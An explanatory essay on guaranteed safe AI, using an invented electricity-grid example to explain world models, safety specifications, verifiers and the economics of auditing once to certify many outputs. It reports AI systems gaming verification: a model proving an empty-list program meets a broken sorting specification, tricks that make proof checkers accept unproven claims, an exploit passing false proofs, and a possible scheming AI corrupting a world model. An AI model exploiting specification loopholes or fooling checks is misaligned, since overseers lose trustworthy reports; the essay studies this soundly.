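# Auditing a World Model Once to Certify Many AI Outputs

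## The world model, the specification and the certificate

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system's output has to pass a mathematical check before anyone acts on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Developers mostly look for unsafe behaviour by testing a system, which the paper considers inadequate because a clean result only means that those particular tests found none. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. For AI in dangerous settings, Dalrymple and colleagues want standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. These would require a numerical bound on the risk, with an argument for it that outsiders can inspect.

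The argument depends on a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the part of the world that matters for safety. It also depends on a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes in that model are acceptable. A program called the verifier checks whether an output satisfies the specification relative to the model. If it does, the verifier issues a certificate, checkable evidence for that one output, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. Much of the appeal is that people would examine the model and the specification once, and machines could then certify any number of outputs against them.

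A verifier without a world model could still enforce rules about the output itself, for instance that no power station appears twice in a list of instructions. But it could not check outcomes, such as whether following the list will overheat a cable, because that requires some description of the cable.

### One schedule for one hour

Suppose an AI proposes a new schedule every hour for one region's electricity grid. The region and its numbers are invented for illustration. It has a gas-fired power station, a battery, a wind farm and a line to the neighbouring grid, which supplies the rest of the electricity the region needs. For the coming hour, the schedule sets the power station's output at 400 megawatts (MW) and the battery's discharge at 50 MW. The AI can't control the wind or what people switch on.

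The world model consists of one equation and two ranges. The flow on the line equals demand minus wind, gas and battery output. Demand will be between 940 and 1,060 MW, and the wind farm will produce between 120 and 260 MW. The specification forbids any flow above 500 MW, the load at which the line overheats. A usable specification would also cover voltage, frequency and the sudden loss of a power station, but one limit is enough to show how a schedule is checked.

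The verifier looks for the worst case that the model allows, which is high demand with little wind: 1,060 − 120 − 400 − 50 = 490 MW. That is under the limit, so the schedule gets its certificate. The certified claim is that the line will carry at most 490 MW during this hour under this schedule, provided that the equation holds and demand and wind stay within their ranges. If the AI had proposed 380 MW of gas, the worst case would have been 510 MW and the verifier would have refused to certify the schedule. The AI could then try again, or the operators could fall back on a cautious schedule that they keep ready. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a trustworthy backup like this because people can't simply switch off a system that safety depends on. They also point out that verification is easier over short horizons, which helps here because the schedule covers one hour.

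Here the whole check is a subtraction. Finding a proof may be very hard for a real grid, which has thousands of lines and machines that react to one another in fractions of a second. Checking a finished proof is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof. Ammann also relies on checking being easier than finding in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at ARIA (the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency). She concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, so she proposes training a second network to act as the certificate. The classic model for this is the Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that keeps falling as a system settles. Finding such a function proves that the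 system settles, and confirming that it falls is much easier than finding it.

A certificate can also be weaker than a yes-or-no proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, allows a proven upper limit on a probability ("at most a 1% chance that this part gets hotter than 15°C"). An estimate that provably approaches the right answer as the computer runs longer is weaker still, because nobody can be sure how close it is when the computer stops.

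Dalrymple and colleagues also state the framework in symbols. A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state of the world from S and an action from A, and it returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The P means "set of", and it lets the modeller keep several distributions without choosing among them. A specification ψ takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. An hourly schedule is about the simplest kind of policy, a fixed list of actions that doesn't depend on what happens in the meantime. For the grid, ψ could be the probability that the line stays within its limit, and the operators might require exactly 1 or accept anything above 0.999999.

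### Being right without being exact

The grid model gives a range for the flow on the line, from 230 to 490 MW, rather than predicting an exact figure. On an ordinary evening, demand might be 1,010 MW and wind 190 MW, and the line would carry 370 MW. The range is wide but correct, and for safety only the upper bound has to be correct.

A model of this kind is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows at least everything the real system can do, so whatever is proved safe in the model is safe in reality. The model may include evenings that never occur, such as a record peak in demand on a nearly windless night, but it must not leave out any evening that can occur. The framework handles human behaviour the same way. Nobody can predict when a million households will put the kettle on, so the modeller specifies a range of behaviour and the verifier has to confirm that the schedule is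 safe for that whole range.

This kind of caution has drawbacks. In the example, with the battery at 50 MW, a schedule can pass only if the gas station produces at least 390 MW. If the engineers lose confidence in the wind forecast and lower its floor from 120 to 60 MW, the minimum rises to 450 MW, and the region burns the extra gas every hour, even when the wind blows as forecast. *In response to critiques* gives a similar example from biology. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

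A model that allows too much is useless. If this one allowed demand of up to 2,000 MW, no schedule in this region could pass, and the verifier would correctly refuse them all. Critics think most attempts will end this way. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be sound and still rule anything out. That goes too far as a claim about every domain, since a bound on the flow through one line can be sound and still rule things out. The objection is much stronger where the science is thin or single human decisions matter. The essay itself excludes chatbots for that reason, and names electrical grids among the good candidates. Even for those, the general mathematics is unfinished. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 teams working on the theory, with sound over-approximation of many domains as a goal.

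### Audit, verification and monitoring

Suppose the line can carry 500 MW in spring but only 450 MW on a hot afternoon, when the air cools it less, and the model uses 500 MW year-round. In July the AI proposes its schedule, the verifier finds a worst-case load of 490 MW on the line, and the schedule is certified. That afternoon, demand is 1,050 MW and wind supplies 125 MW. The line carries 475 MW and overheats because this exceeds its actual limit of 450 MW.

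The mistake was in the model, and the verifier did its job correctly. Verification is a logical check, done by machine, of whether an output complies with the specification, given the model. A better theorem prover would have reached the same answer faster. Finding the mistake is the job of an audit, in which people examine whether the model and the specification are fit to rely on. This takes judgement and knowledge of power lines, but the auditors don't need to look at any schedules. Ammann makes the broader point that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine these carefully.

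Monitoring is a third activity, carried out during operation. A runtime monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and signals a mismatch. It might not have helped in July. A flow of 475 MW is well within what the model allows, so a monitor that measured only the flow would not have signalled a mismatch. Only a thermometer on the line would have revealed the error.

### What a full audit examines

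Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. At their Level 3, the model is a probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several, that human domain experts have fully audited. A causal model represents which quantities affect which others, so one can ask what would happen if the operators reduced the gas station's output, and not only what usually accompanies low output. A machine may have helped to write the model. *In response to critiques* supports using AI to assist the modellers but opposes full automation, because an error, or a deliberate trick by a scheming AI, could then enter the model.

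The definition of Level 3 comes without a checklist for the word "fully". The parts of the framework suggest one all the same.

An auditor of the grid model would probably start with its variables. The model has to describe the world finely enough to express the specification, and a model that contains only megawatts cannot express a limit on voltage. The auditor would then check the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. The invented model lets the gas station jump to 400 MW at the top of the hour. If the station was running at 300 MW and actually needs twenty minutes to climb, the worst-case flow during the climb is up to 590 MW, and the certificate is false for as long as the flow can exceed 490 MW. For each parameter, such as the 500 MW rating or the 120 MW floor for wind, the auditor would want to know who measured it, when and in what weather.

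The July accident also shows why a model needs a stated domain of validity, the range of conditions in which it is claimed to hold. A rating of 500 MW would have been acceptable in a model whose stated domain included only air temperatures below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on stating the domain, because a modeller's assumptions may hold only part of the time and the model has to represent when.

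The specification also has to be audited. If a rule protects only the line, it permits a schedule that cuts off a whole district to do so. A human dispatcher would never read the rule that way, but an AI that searches hard for cheap schedules may well find one that does this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for what people want can match it well in normal use but stop matching it once a system optimises for the stand-in. They also want collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, so engineers cannot settle this part of the audit alone.

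### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has backed these ideas with £59m through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple launched. In its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an output only after verification.

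One of the projects involves a real grid, similar to the invented one. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes the SAGEflex team's work on AI agents that would coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. Grid operators have so far avoided the technique because it lacks safety guarantees, and part of the team's task is to write rigorous safety specifications.

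In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning strand, under which a non-profit would have received £18m to develop the AI capabilities that the workflow needs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive in ordinary frontier models anyway, and that he would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants. Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, writes in the 2026 thesis that the £18m has moved to the languages, databases and proof checkers that AI agents and their human auditors would use. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before, and is redirecting the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

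The physical applications lost the most from this. ARIA cancelled a planned second call for them, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, although existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA says that the call rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events have falsified this hypothesis. Energy dispatch remains in the thesis as a possible later application.

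ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, and *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay about the programme, reports that £20m is available for such work. On 4 September 2026 the agency opened a further, rolling call, with a first cut-off on 31 October. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page asks for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams will build the software in eight-week sprints while a separate red team attacks the results.

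Software also needs a world model, but a small one. In Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of translating a program from one language to another, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. It doesn't need assumptions such as a lower bound on wind. ARIA's first results will therefore probably show more about how much work it takes to find and check proofs than about how much it takes to audit a model of something like a power grid.

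## How one audit is meant to pay for many certificates

Dalrymple and colleagues make the cost argument for guaranteed safe AI in a single paragraph near the end of their paper. A developer who relies on thorough testing has to pay for a large set of evaluations, presumably again for every new AI system. Under some forms of guaranteed safe AI, most of the expense might come only once and be amortized, or spread, over later systems. Once people have settled on a satisfactory specification and researchers have built verification methods that scale, checking the next AI system against the same specification could cost much less.

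They say only that guaranteed safe AI "may" produce solutions with amortised costs, that "some approaches" may allow this for "most" of the costs, and that new systems "could likely" be cheaper to verify. Two paragraphs later, they put guaranteed safe AI at the expensive end of the range of safety methods and evaluations at the cheap end. These statements are compatible if the first use is expensive and later uses are cheap, but then the saving depends on the number of later uses.

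Ammann repeats the claim in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original paragraph mentions reusing specifications, and she adds the world model, which is probably the larger part of the work for anything physical.

Both versions concern new AI systems. Reuse across outputs is a further and much bigger claim. Suppose the grid operator replaces its scheduling AI every year. Over five years, reuse across AI systems means relying on the audited model for five AIs, while reuse across outputs means relying on it for 43,800 hourly schedules. The design does point towards the bigger claim, since every output has to pass the verifier, and a schedule's certificate is equally good whichever AI wrote the schedule. But every hour there is a new schedule, which needs its own certificate and may depend on circumstances the auditors never saw.

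### The cost of one output

Let A be the cost of the first audit and N the number of outputs that the verifier certifies under it. Each output has two further costs. Finding and checking its certificate costs v. Checking the conditions that belong to that output alone, such as whether this hour's forecast is up to date, costs a. The total for N outputs is A + N(v + a), and dividing by N gives the average:

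cost per output = A/N + v + a

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. However many outputs share the audit, the cost of each stays above v + a.

The alternative is case-by-case review, in which people judge each output separately at a cost of c. The two methods cost the same when A + N(v + a) = Nc, which gives the break-even number of outputs:

N* = A/(c − v − a)

If v + a is as large as c, there is no break-even point, and no volume of outputs will pay for the audit.

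For the invented grid, suppose A is £2m, which might pay ten specialists for a year. Suppose also that v is £2, a is £20 and c is £200, which might pay for two hours of an engineer's time. These prices are illustrative. Each certified schedule then saves £178 compared with case-by-case review, so the audit pays for itself after about 11,240 schedules. At one schedule an hour, or 8,760 a year, that takes about 1.3 years.

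| Time since the audit | Schedules certified | Audit cost per schedule | Total cost per schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,760 | £228 | £250 |
| 1.3 years | 11,240 | £178 | £200 |
| 5 years | 43,800 | £46 | £68 |
| 10 years | 87,600 | £23 | £45 |
| No limit | No limit | £0 | £22 |

The price of proofs, v, hardly matters in this example. If v fell from £2 to nothing, the operator would break even only five days sooner. If a rose from £20 to £100, breaking even would take 2.3 years instead of 1.3, and the cost per schedule could never fall below £102. Research on automated proof reduces v, which is already the smallest cost in the example.

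Even when an engineer's review of a schedule takes as much work as using the verifier, the two methods may not be equally safe. An engineer who reads the schedule for two hours gives an opinion, while the verifier produces a proof. However, one mistake in the audited model can affect every certificate that relies on it.

### Paying for the audit again

So far the audit lasts for ever. Suppose instead that the operator needs λ re-audits a year, each costing R, and certifies q outputs a year. The yearly bill is q(v + a) + λR, so in the long run:

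cost per output = v + a + λR/q

The cost of the first audit drops out of this formula because its share per output eventually becomes negligible. The renewal cost per output doesn't shrink as the system keeps running. It depends on the number of outputs per year, so it is higher for a system that makes few decisions.

For the grid, every £100,000 a year spent on re-audits adds about £11 to the cost of each schedule. Certification is cheaper than case-by-case review only while re-audits cost less than about £1.56m a year. Their cost depends on how fast the grid changes and how much of the audit must be redone after each change.

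### The incentive to cut corners

Dalrymple and colleagues care about cost mainly because it affects how developers behave. Developers have a reason to disregard an expensive safety measure, so a method that imposes a high "safety tax" loses some of its value. A developer who has to repeat a long set of evaluations for each new system will be tempted to shorten it. Amortizing one audit over many certificates would weaken that temptation.

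The grid numbers partly support this. Once the operator has paid for the audit, skipping the checks on one schedule saves £22, while skipping a case-by-case review would save £200. But a competitor that never commissions an audit saves £2m upfront, and one that commissions a superficial audit saves part of that. The temptation to skimp therefore moves from the individual schedule to the audit. That temptation would be weaker if a regulator, or several operators together, paid for a model that all of them could use.

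The formula leaves out the cost of caution. If the engineers lower the floor for wind from 120 to 60 MW, and the region makes up the difference with gas power that costs £10 more per megawatt-hour than imported power (again an illustrative figure), the operator pays an extra £600 an hour, about 27 times the £22 for certification. An operator who resents this cost will have a strong reason to press the auditors for a less cautious model, even if it has no wish to bypass the verifier.

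### Finding a proof and checking it

The hope is that v will be small, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. In the grid example, the proof only has to combine the bounds on demand and wind with the scheduled output to bound the flow.

On a real network with thousands of lines, engineers often use a linear approximation of how power flows. A proof that one line stays within its limit then has much the same form: a list of weights, one for each constraint in the model, chosen so that the weighted constraints add up to the required bound. Finding the weights means solving a large optimisation problem, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If the weights are wrong, the weighted constraints won't add up to the bound. The checker therefore doesn't need to trust whoever found the weights, even if that was an AI with a motive to deceive.

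Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, relies on this in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In his version, the AI has to supply a proof with its solution, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof, which he calls "a simple and cheap operation". The AI still has to do the searching, and someone has to pay for the computing time, so v includes both finding and checking.

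Checking is also fast only relative to the length of the proof. One bad evening is enough to show that a schedule can overload the line, but a safety certificate has to show that it can't, which requires an argument covering every evening the model allows. For some problems, the shortest known arguments of this kind are far too long for any computer to read.

### How well AI systems write proofs

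For most of the history of formal verification, people did much of the searching, which made it too expensive for nearly all software. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could do this work instead. "Vericoding" is their word for having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three verified-programming languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean, and ran nine off-the-shelf language models on the specifications that passed their quality checks.

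A model received a specification and had to write both the program and the proof. A script first checked the answer for tricks, such as commands that tell the proof checker to accept an unproven statement. The proof checker then either accepted the answer or returned error messages, after which the model could try again. On most tasks it had five attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
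|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass many of the logical steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model must build more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the low score in Lean is due more to training, because the Lean in the models' training data was mostly for mathematics rather than for checking programs.

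The whole project cost about $25,000 in model usage fees. It made 55,397 runs, each of one model on one task, so the average run cost about 45 cents. This figure is rough, since the paper doesn't break the total down and some of it probably went on translating specifications between languages. But it makes £2 for a certificate look plausible, at least for small problems. Hard proofs can cost far more. The paper mentions that Harmonic, an AI company, used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

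These vericoding scores come from 2025 models, and current models can probably beat them, since scores on related tests had been rising steeply. On DafnyBench, an older test in which the program already exists and the model only fills in missing hints for the proof, the best score by a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. Ammann cited a rise from 26% to 63% within a year on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition maths problems. By August 2025, Seed-Prover had reached 99.6%, according to Bursuc and colleagues.

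It is less clear how far the scores carry over to larger systems. Most of the vericoding tasks have solutions of under 100 lines, and the success rate fell as solutions got longer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that reports the same DafnyBench results, describes the benchmark as local repair. DafnyBench doesn't measure whether a model can fix a faulty specification or build a proof that fits into a large existing codebase.

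The cost argument depends more on the success rate than on the price of an attempt. Suppose the grid's verifier obtained a certificate for only 67.5% of schedules, the best single score in Dafny, and engineers reviewed the rest at £200 each. The average saving would drop from £178 to £119.50 per schedule, and break-even would take 1.9 years. At the Lean rate of 17.9%, it would take 7.5 years. The real rate for a grid could be much higher than either, because hourly schedules resemble one another and one proof pattern might fit nearly all of them.

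A high success rate can also be misleading. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of the successful answers by hand. In roughly 9% of them the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation of the original. One specification was supposed to require a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but an error in the formula meant that an empty list always satisfied it. A model wrote a program that returns an empty list whatever the input, and gave a valid proof that the program met the specification. Reducing the effort each proof takes does not prevent this kind of failure, and an AI that is good at finding proofs will also be good at finding such loopholes. A lower v is therefore no reason to reduce A.

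### Amazon's access policies

Amazon Web Services already runs a broadly similar system at enormous volume. It rents out storage and computing power, and its customers write policies that control who can reach their data. A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, so someone who reads the statements one at a time may miss that together they let strangers in.

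*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) gave the policy language a formal semantics, an exact mathematical meaning for everything a customer can write in it. The paper also presented Zelkova, a tool that uses this semantics to answer questions about policies. Zelkova translates a policy and a question, such as whether the policy allows public access, into one logical formula. It then sends the formula to SMT solvers, programs that search for values that would make a formula true. In this example, those values would describe a request from a stranger that the policy allows. If a solver shows that no such request exists, the policy passes.

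In guaranteed safe AI terms, the semantics is the world model, the ban on public access is the specification, and each policy is an output. Zelkova is a good test of whether one formal model can be used for a very large number of checks. It doesn't test whether the method can contain a dangerous AI, because people write most of these policies.

Whalen, in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, reports that Amazon uses these solvers more than a billion times a day. His count includes other work, such as checks of code and hardware, but customers' security policies are among the main uses. At that volume, the fixed cost per run is very small. If the formal model had cost £100m (an invented and surely excessive figure), spreading that over a single day's billion runs would come to 10p per run. The running cost is small too, since Amazon wants 99% of Zelkova's proofs to finish within 160 milliseconds.

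That speed is surprising because Backes and colleagues classify the underlying problem as PSPACE-complete, a class for which no known method is fast in every case. Ordinary policies are mostly easy, but occasionally a solver runs out of time. Amazon then treats the customer's storage as public and blocks access to it, which is safe but can lock out people who are entitled to access. Unlike the certificates described above, the solver's answer doesn't always come with a proof that a separate program can check. Amazon's engineers have asked solver developers for such proofs.

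This domain is unusually favourable for three reasons. Amazon wrote the software that decides on each request, so the model describes the company's own rules and doesn't have to describe natural processes such as wind. Whether a policy allows public access depends almost entirely on its text, so a is close to zero. And a vast number of customers write policies in the same language and want answers to the same few questions.

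Even here, people had to make judgements. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one way a policy can count as public is by admitting more than a certain number of internet addresses. Someone had to choose that number, and the same number now applies to every customer.

Other judgements are harder to reuse across many cases. Amazon's engineers concluded that ordinary customers would not write specifications, however good the tool was. They built another service that lists who outside a customer's organisation has access to what, and the customer then decides whether each case is intentional. The automated reasoning takes little effort, but a person still has to review every finding.

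A grid operator has much less to gain from volume. The invented region needs only one schedule per hour, or 24 a day, and the operator can't increase that number. Amazon's solver runs a billion times a day, about 40 million times as often. The operator could offer its model to other regions, but their lines have different ratings and their wind farms have different weather, so auditors would have to repeat part of the work for each region.

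### Many narrow applications

A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for an estimate of how much valuable work would remain if people could use powerful AI safely only on tasks where they can formally verify the results. Ammann's essay gives no figure. She writes that scientists understand many valuable domains well enough, more than one might expect, including supply chains, research processes and electrical grids. Another commenter found the case frustrating because advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the urgent need for guarantees on current and near-future AI when they argue that it is important.

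In her essay, Ammann accepts that each application may be narrow, but expects to achieve wide coverage by producing many of them with a common workflow. AI assistants would suggest parts of each formal model, propose edits and look for counterexamples that reveal gaps.

This is a reasonable answer about coverage, but it weakens the cost argument because each narrow application needs its own model and its own audit. Auditing fifty applications would cost fifty times A unless the shared workflow makes each audit cheaper, and each application has to break even separately. For a water company whose AI makes 500 decisions a year, at the same illustrative prices as the grid, a £2m audit would take more than 22 years to pay for itself. The audit would have to cost no more than £178,000 to break even within two years.

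AI assistance might bring A that low for some audits. But Ammann opposes fully automating the modelling and wants people to be able to audit the result, so the time those people need to understand the model limits how far A can fall.

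## How thorough a shared audit has to be

The break-even calculation used a fixed audit price of £2m, whether the operator certifies 10,000 schedules or a million. But a flaw that the auditors miss does more damage when more certificates depend on the model, so a larger N justifies a more thorough audit. The extra thoroughness could cost enough to cancel the saving from volume.

### One flaw behind every certificate

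If an engineer reviews schedules one at a time and wrongly approves 1 in 1,000, with each mistake independent of the others, she will approve about ten bad ones in 10,000 schedules, a little more than a year's worth. There is a 96% chance that the number falls between 4 and 16. If the operator relies on certificates instead, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the audited model has a flaw that makes all of them worthless, the expected number of bad approvals is again ten. But there is a 99.9% chance of no bad approvals and a 0.1% chance of 10,000.

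Checking twice helps guard against an engineer's mistakes but not against errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two safeguards that each fail with probability 1/n will both fail with probability 1/n², provided that the failures are independent. A second engineer's mistakes might be nearly independent of the first's, but a second run of the verifier on the same model will give the same answer even if that answer is wrong.

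A worthless certificate doesn't always lead to an accident. In the July example, every certificate issued for a hot afternoon relied on a false rating, but the line overheated only when the flow exceeded its true limit. The average loss per output while the flaw remains, L, is therefore easier to work with. The grid needs 8,760 schedules a year, so if a flaw causes one £876,000 accident a year, L is £100.

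### The best amount to spend

Let p₀ be the probability that the model has a serious flaw before anyone audits it. Assume that auditing finds flaws at a constant rate, so that after the operator spends A, the probability that the flaw is still there is p₀·e^(−A/k). Here k is the spending that cuts this probability to about 37% of what it was. Assume also that nobody notices a surviving flaw until the operator has used all N outputs. The audit and the expected loss together cost

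A + N·L·p₀·e^(−A/k)

One more pound of auditing reduces the expected loss by (N·L·p₀/k)·e^(−A/k) pounds. The operator should keep spending until that saving has fallen to exactly one pound, which gives

A* = k·ln(N·L·p₀/k)

If k = £200,000, L = £100 and p₀ = 0.5, the best audit for 10,000 outputs costs about £183,000 and leaves a 20% chance that the flaw survives. For a million outputs, it costs about £1.1m and leaves a 0.2% chance. A hundred times as many outputs justify only about six times the spending, so the audit cost per output falls from about £18 to £1.10. Each tenfold increase in the number of outputs adds about £460,000 to the cost of the best audit.

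For fewer than 4,000 outputs the logarithm is negative, so even the first pound of auditing costs more than it saves. The formula is just as sensitive to L as to N. On these assumptions, the £2m audit of the grid would be the right size for five years of schedules only if a missed flaw cost about £200,000 per schedule.

### When the remaining flaws are harder to find

The favourable result depends on the constant rate, which means that the tenth £200,000 removes the same share of the remaining risk as the first. That would be true if every new examination of the model had the same chance of catching the flaw, however many had already missed it. But auditors tend to find the obvious flaws first, so a flaw that has survived several examinations is probably hard to find.

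This less favourable case can be modelled by a power law, in which the flaw survives with probability p₀/(1 + A/k). This probability falls almost as fast as before at first, but much more slowly later. The best audit then costs k·(√(N·L·p₀/k) − 1), so spending grows roughly with the square root of N rather than its logarithm. The table uses the same illustrative values of k, L and p₀ for both cases.

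| How auditing finds flaws | Outputs | Best audit | Audit cost per output | Chance that the flaw survives | Audit plus expected loss, per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 10,000 | £183,000 | £18 | 20% | £38 |
| Constant rate | 1,000,000 | £1.1m | £1.10 | 0.2% | £1.30 |
| Power law | 10,000 | £116,000 | £12 | 32% | £43 |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | £2.96m | £2.96 | 3.2% | £6.12 |

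The total per output falls with volume in both cases. It can't rise under any such curve, because an operator with more outputs could always buy the same audit and divide its cost among more of them. However, the total may level off. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that no audit would reveal, every output carries at least £1 of expected loss. Certifying more outputs doesn't reduce this loss per output, because the flaw affects the new ones too.

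The two curves differ far more when someone sets a limit on the risk itself, as guaranteed safe AI is meant to allow. If a regulator wanted at most a 1-in-100,000 chance that the flaw survives, the audit would cost about £2.2m at the constant rate but £10bn under the power law.

There is little data on which curve is closer to the truth. Some comes from *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can build formally verified software. While assembling it, the team had AI systems try to prove that its specifications were faulty, then checked each claimed fault by hand. This process found 38 defective specifications in nine of the released benchmark's 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and Codex found 30, with 25 in common, so Claude alone would have missed five and Codex alone would have missed eight.

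Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches in this way. Here the method gives 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40 defects, which would leave only two undiscovered. But it assumes that the two auditors miss defects independently. If some defects are hard for both to find, the estimate is too low. The audit also looked only for specifications that were false of the reference program, impossible to satisfy or in conflict with one another, so it did not check for specifications that were merely too weak.

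In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write a set of proof checkers along with their specifications and proofs. One specification went through six reviews, and four of them found serious defects. The fourth found a working exploit that let a false proof pass every check. The agents' own validation tool had reported complete success each time. Nearly all the agents, including the reviewers, used the same model, and Philipp warns that running them in separate sessions doesn't make their errors independent. A tenth review by the same model may therefore add much less assurance than the first.

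### Where bugs in verified systems have been

Auditors can get more for their money if they know where to look. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers at once and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The researchers found 16 bugs:

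| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its users | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

Researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The proofs seem to have worked, and the failures came from the assumptions they relied on. For instance, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages.

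One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. A client that gets no reply may resend its request, and the server has to recognise the duplicate to avoid carrying it out twice. The server did this correctly, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but disagreed that it was a bug, since their notion of correctness didn't include this property. Only people can settle such a disagreement, and they need to do so before anyone relies on the proof.

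Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code and specifications, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on, so an audit that concentrates on the equivalent parts of a world model might have a much lower k than one that treats every line alike. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and a model of a power grid has to match the world in far more places.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found a similar pattern in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Of 13 vulnerabilities that had escaped verification, nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. One was a wrong constant in the formula for decompressing data, and Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) explains that this formula defined correctness for the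 entire decompression process. Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, is in a public dispute with the company Cryspen over libcrux, so his account is not neutral. But Cryspen itself, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledges several bugs over nine years in HACL*, another verified library.

Simplifying a model can also introduce errors. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a protocol in which one step of the specification corresponds to several operations that run at the same time in the software. Bugs that depend on the order of those operations can't appear in the model. The grid model has the same weakness when it lets the gas station jump to 400 MW at the top of the hour.

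Bugs in the tools can affect even more certificates, because many models share the same tools. When the theorem prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that any program had passed, including one that asserted a falsehood. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports bugs in commercial programs that engineers rely on to approve hardware designs, and Philipp found three proof checkers that accept proofs of false statements. If ten grid operators use a faulty checker, all ten are exposed, even if each audited its own model carefully.

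### An AI that searches for what passes

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component fails only if it contains a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching gap. Programmers rarely produce such a pair by accident. A system that keeps trying until something passes is much more likely to produce one, because the verifier rejects its other mistakes and lets the matching ones through.

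It takes little intelligence to disable part of a program without failing verification. In one experiment, a tool disabled random pieces of code and checked whether the program still passed. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to turn off the handling of duplicates in a version that still passed.

Imported power is cheaper than gas in the grid illustration, so an AI searching for low cost will import as much as the model allows. With the battery at 50 MW, it will set the gas station to 390 MW every hour, the lowest output that passes, which makes the worst-case flow exactly 500 MW. A cautious human dispatcher might have used 450 MW of gas, for a worst case of 440 MW, and might never discover that the line can carry only 450 MW in July. The AI will overheat the line on any hot afternoon when demand exceeds wind by more than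 890 MW, even if it has no motive to cause harm and nobody has told it about the false rating.

Learned models have the same problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Dalrymple and colleagues try to limit optimisation pressure by requiring safety specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, which removes the incentive to keep maximising a safety score. However, the grid AI still gains from cutting costs right up to the limit.

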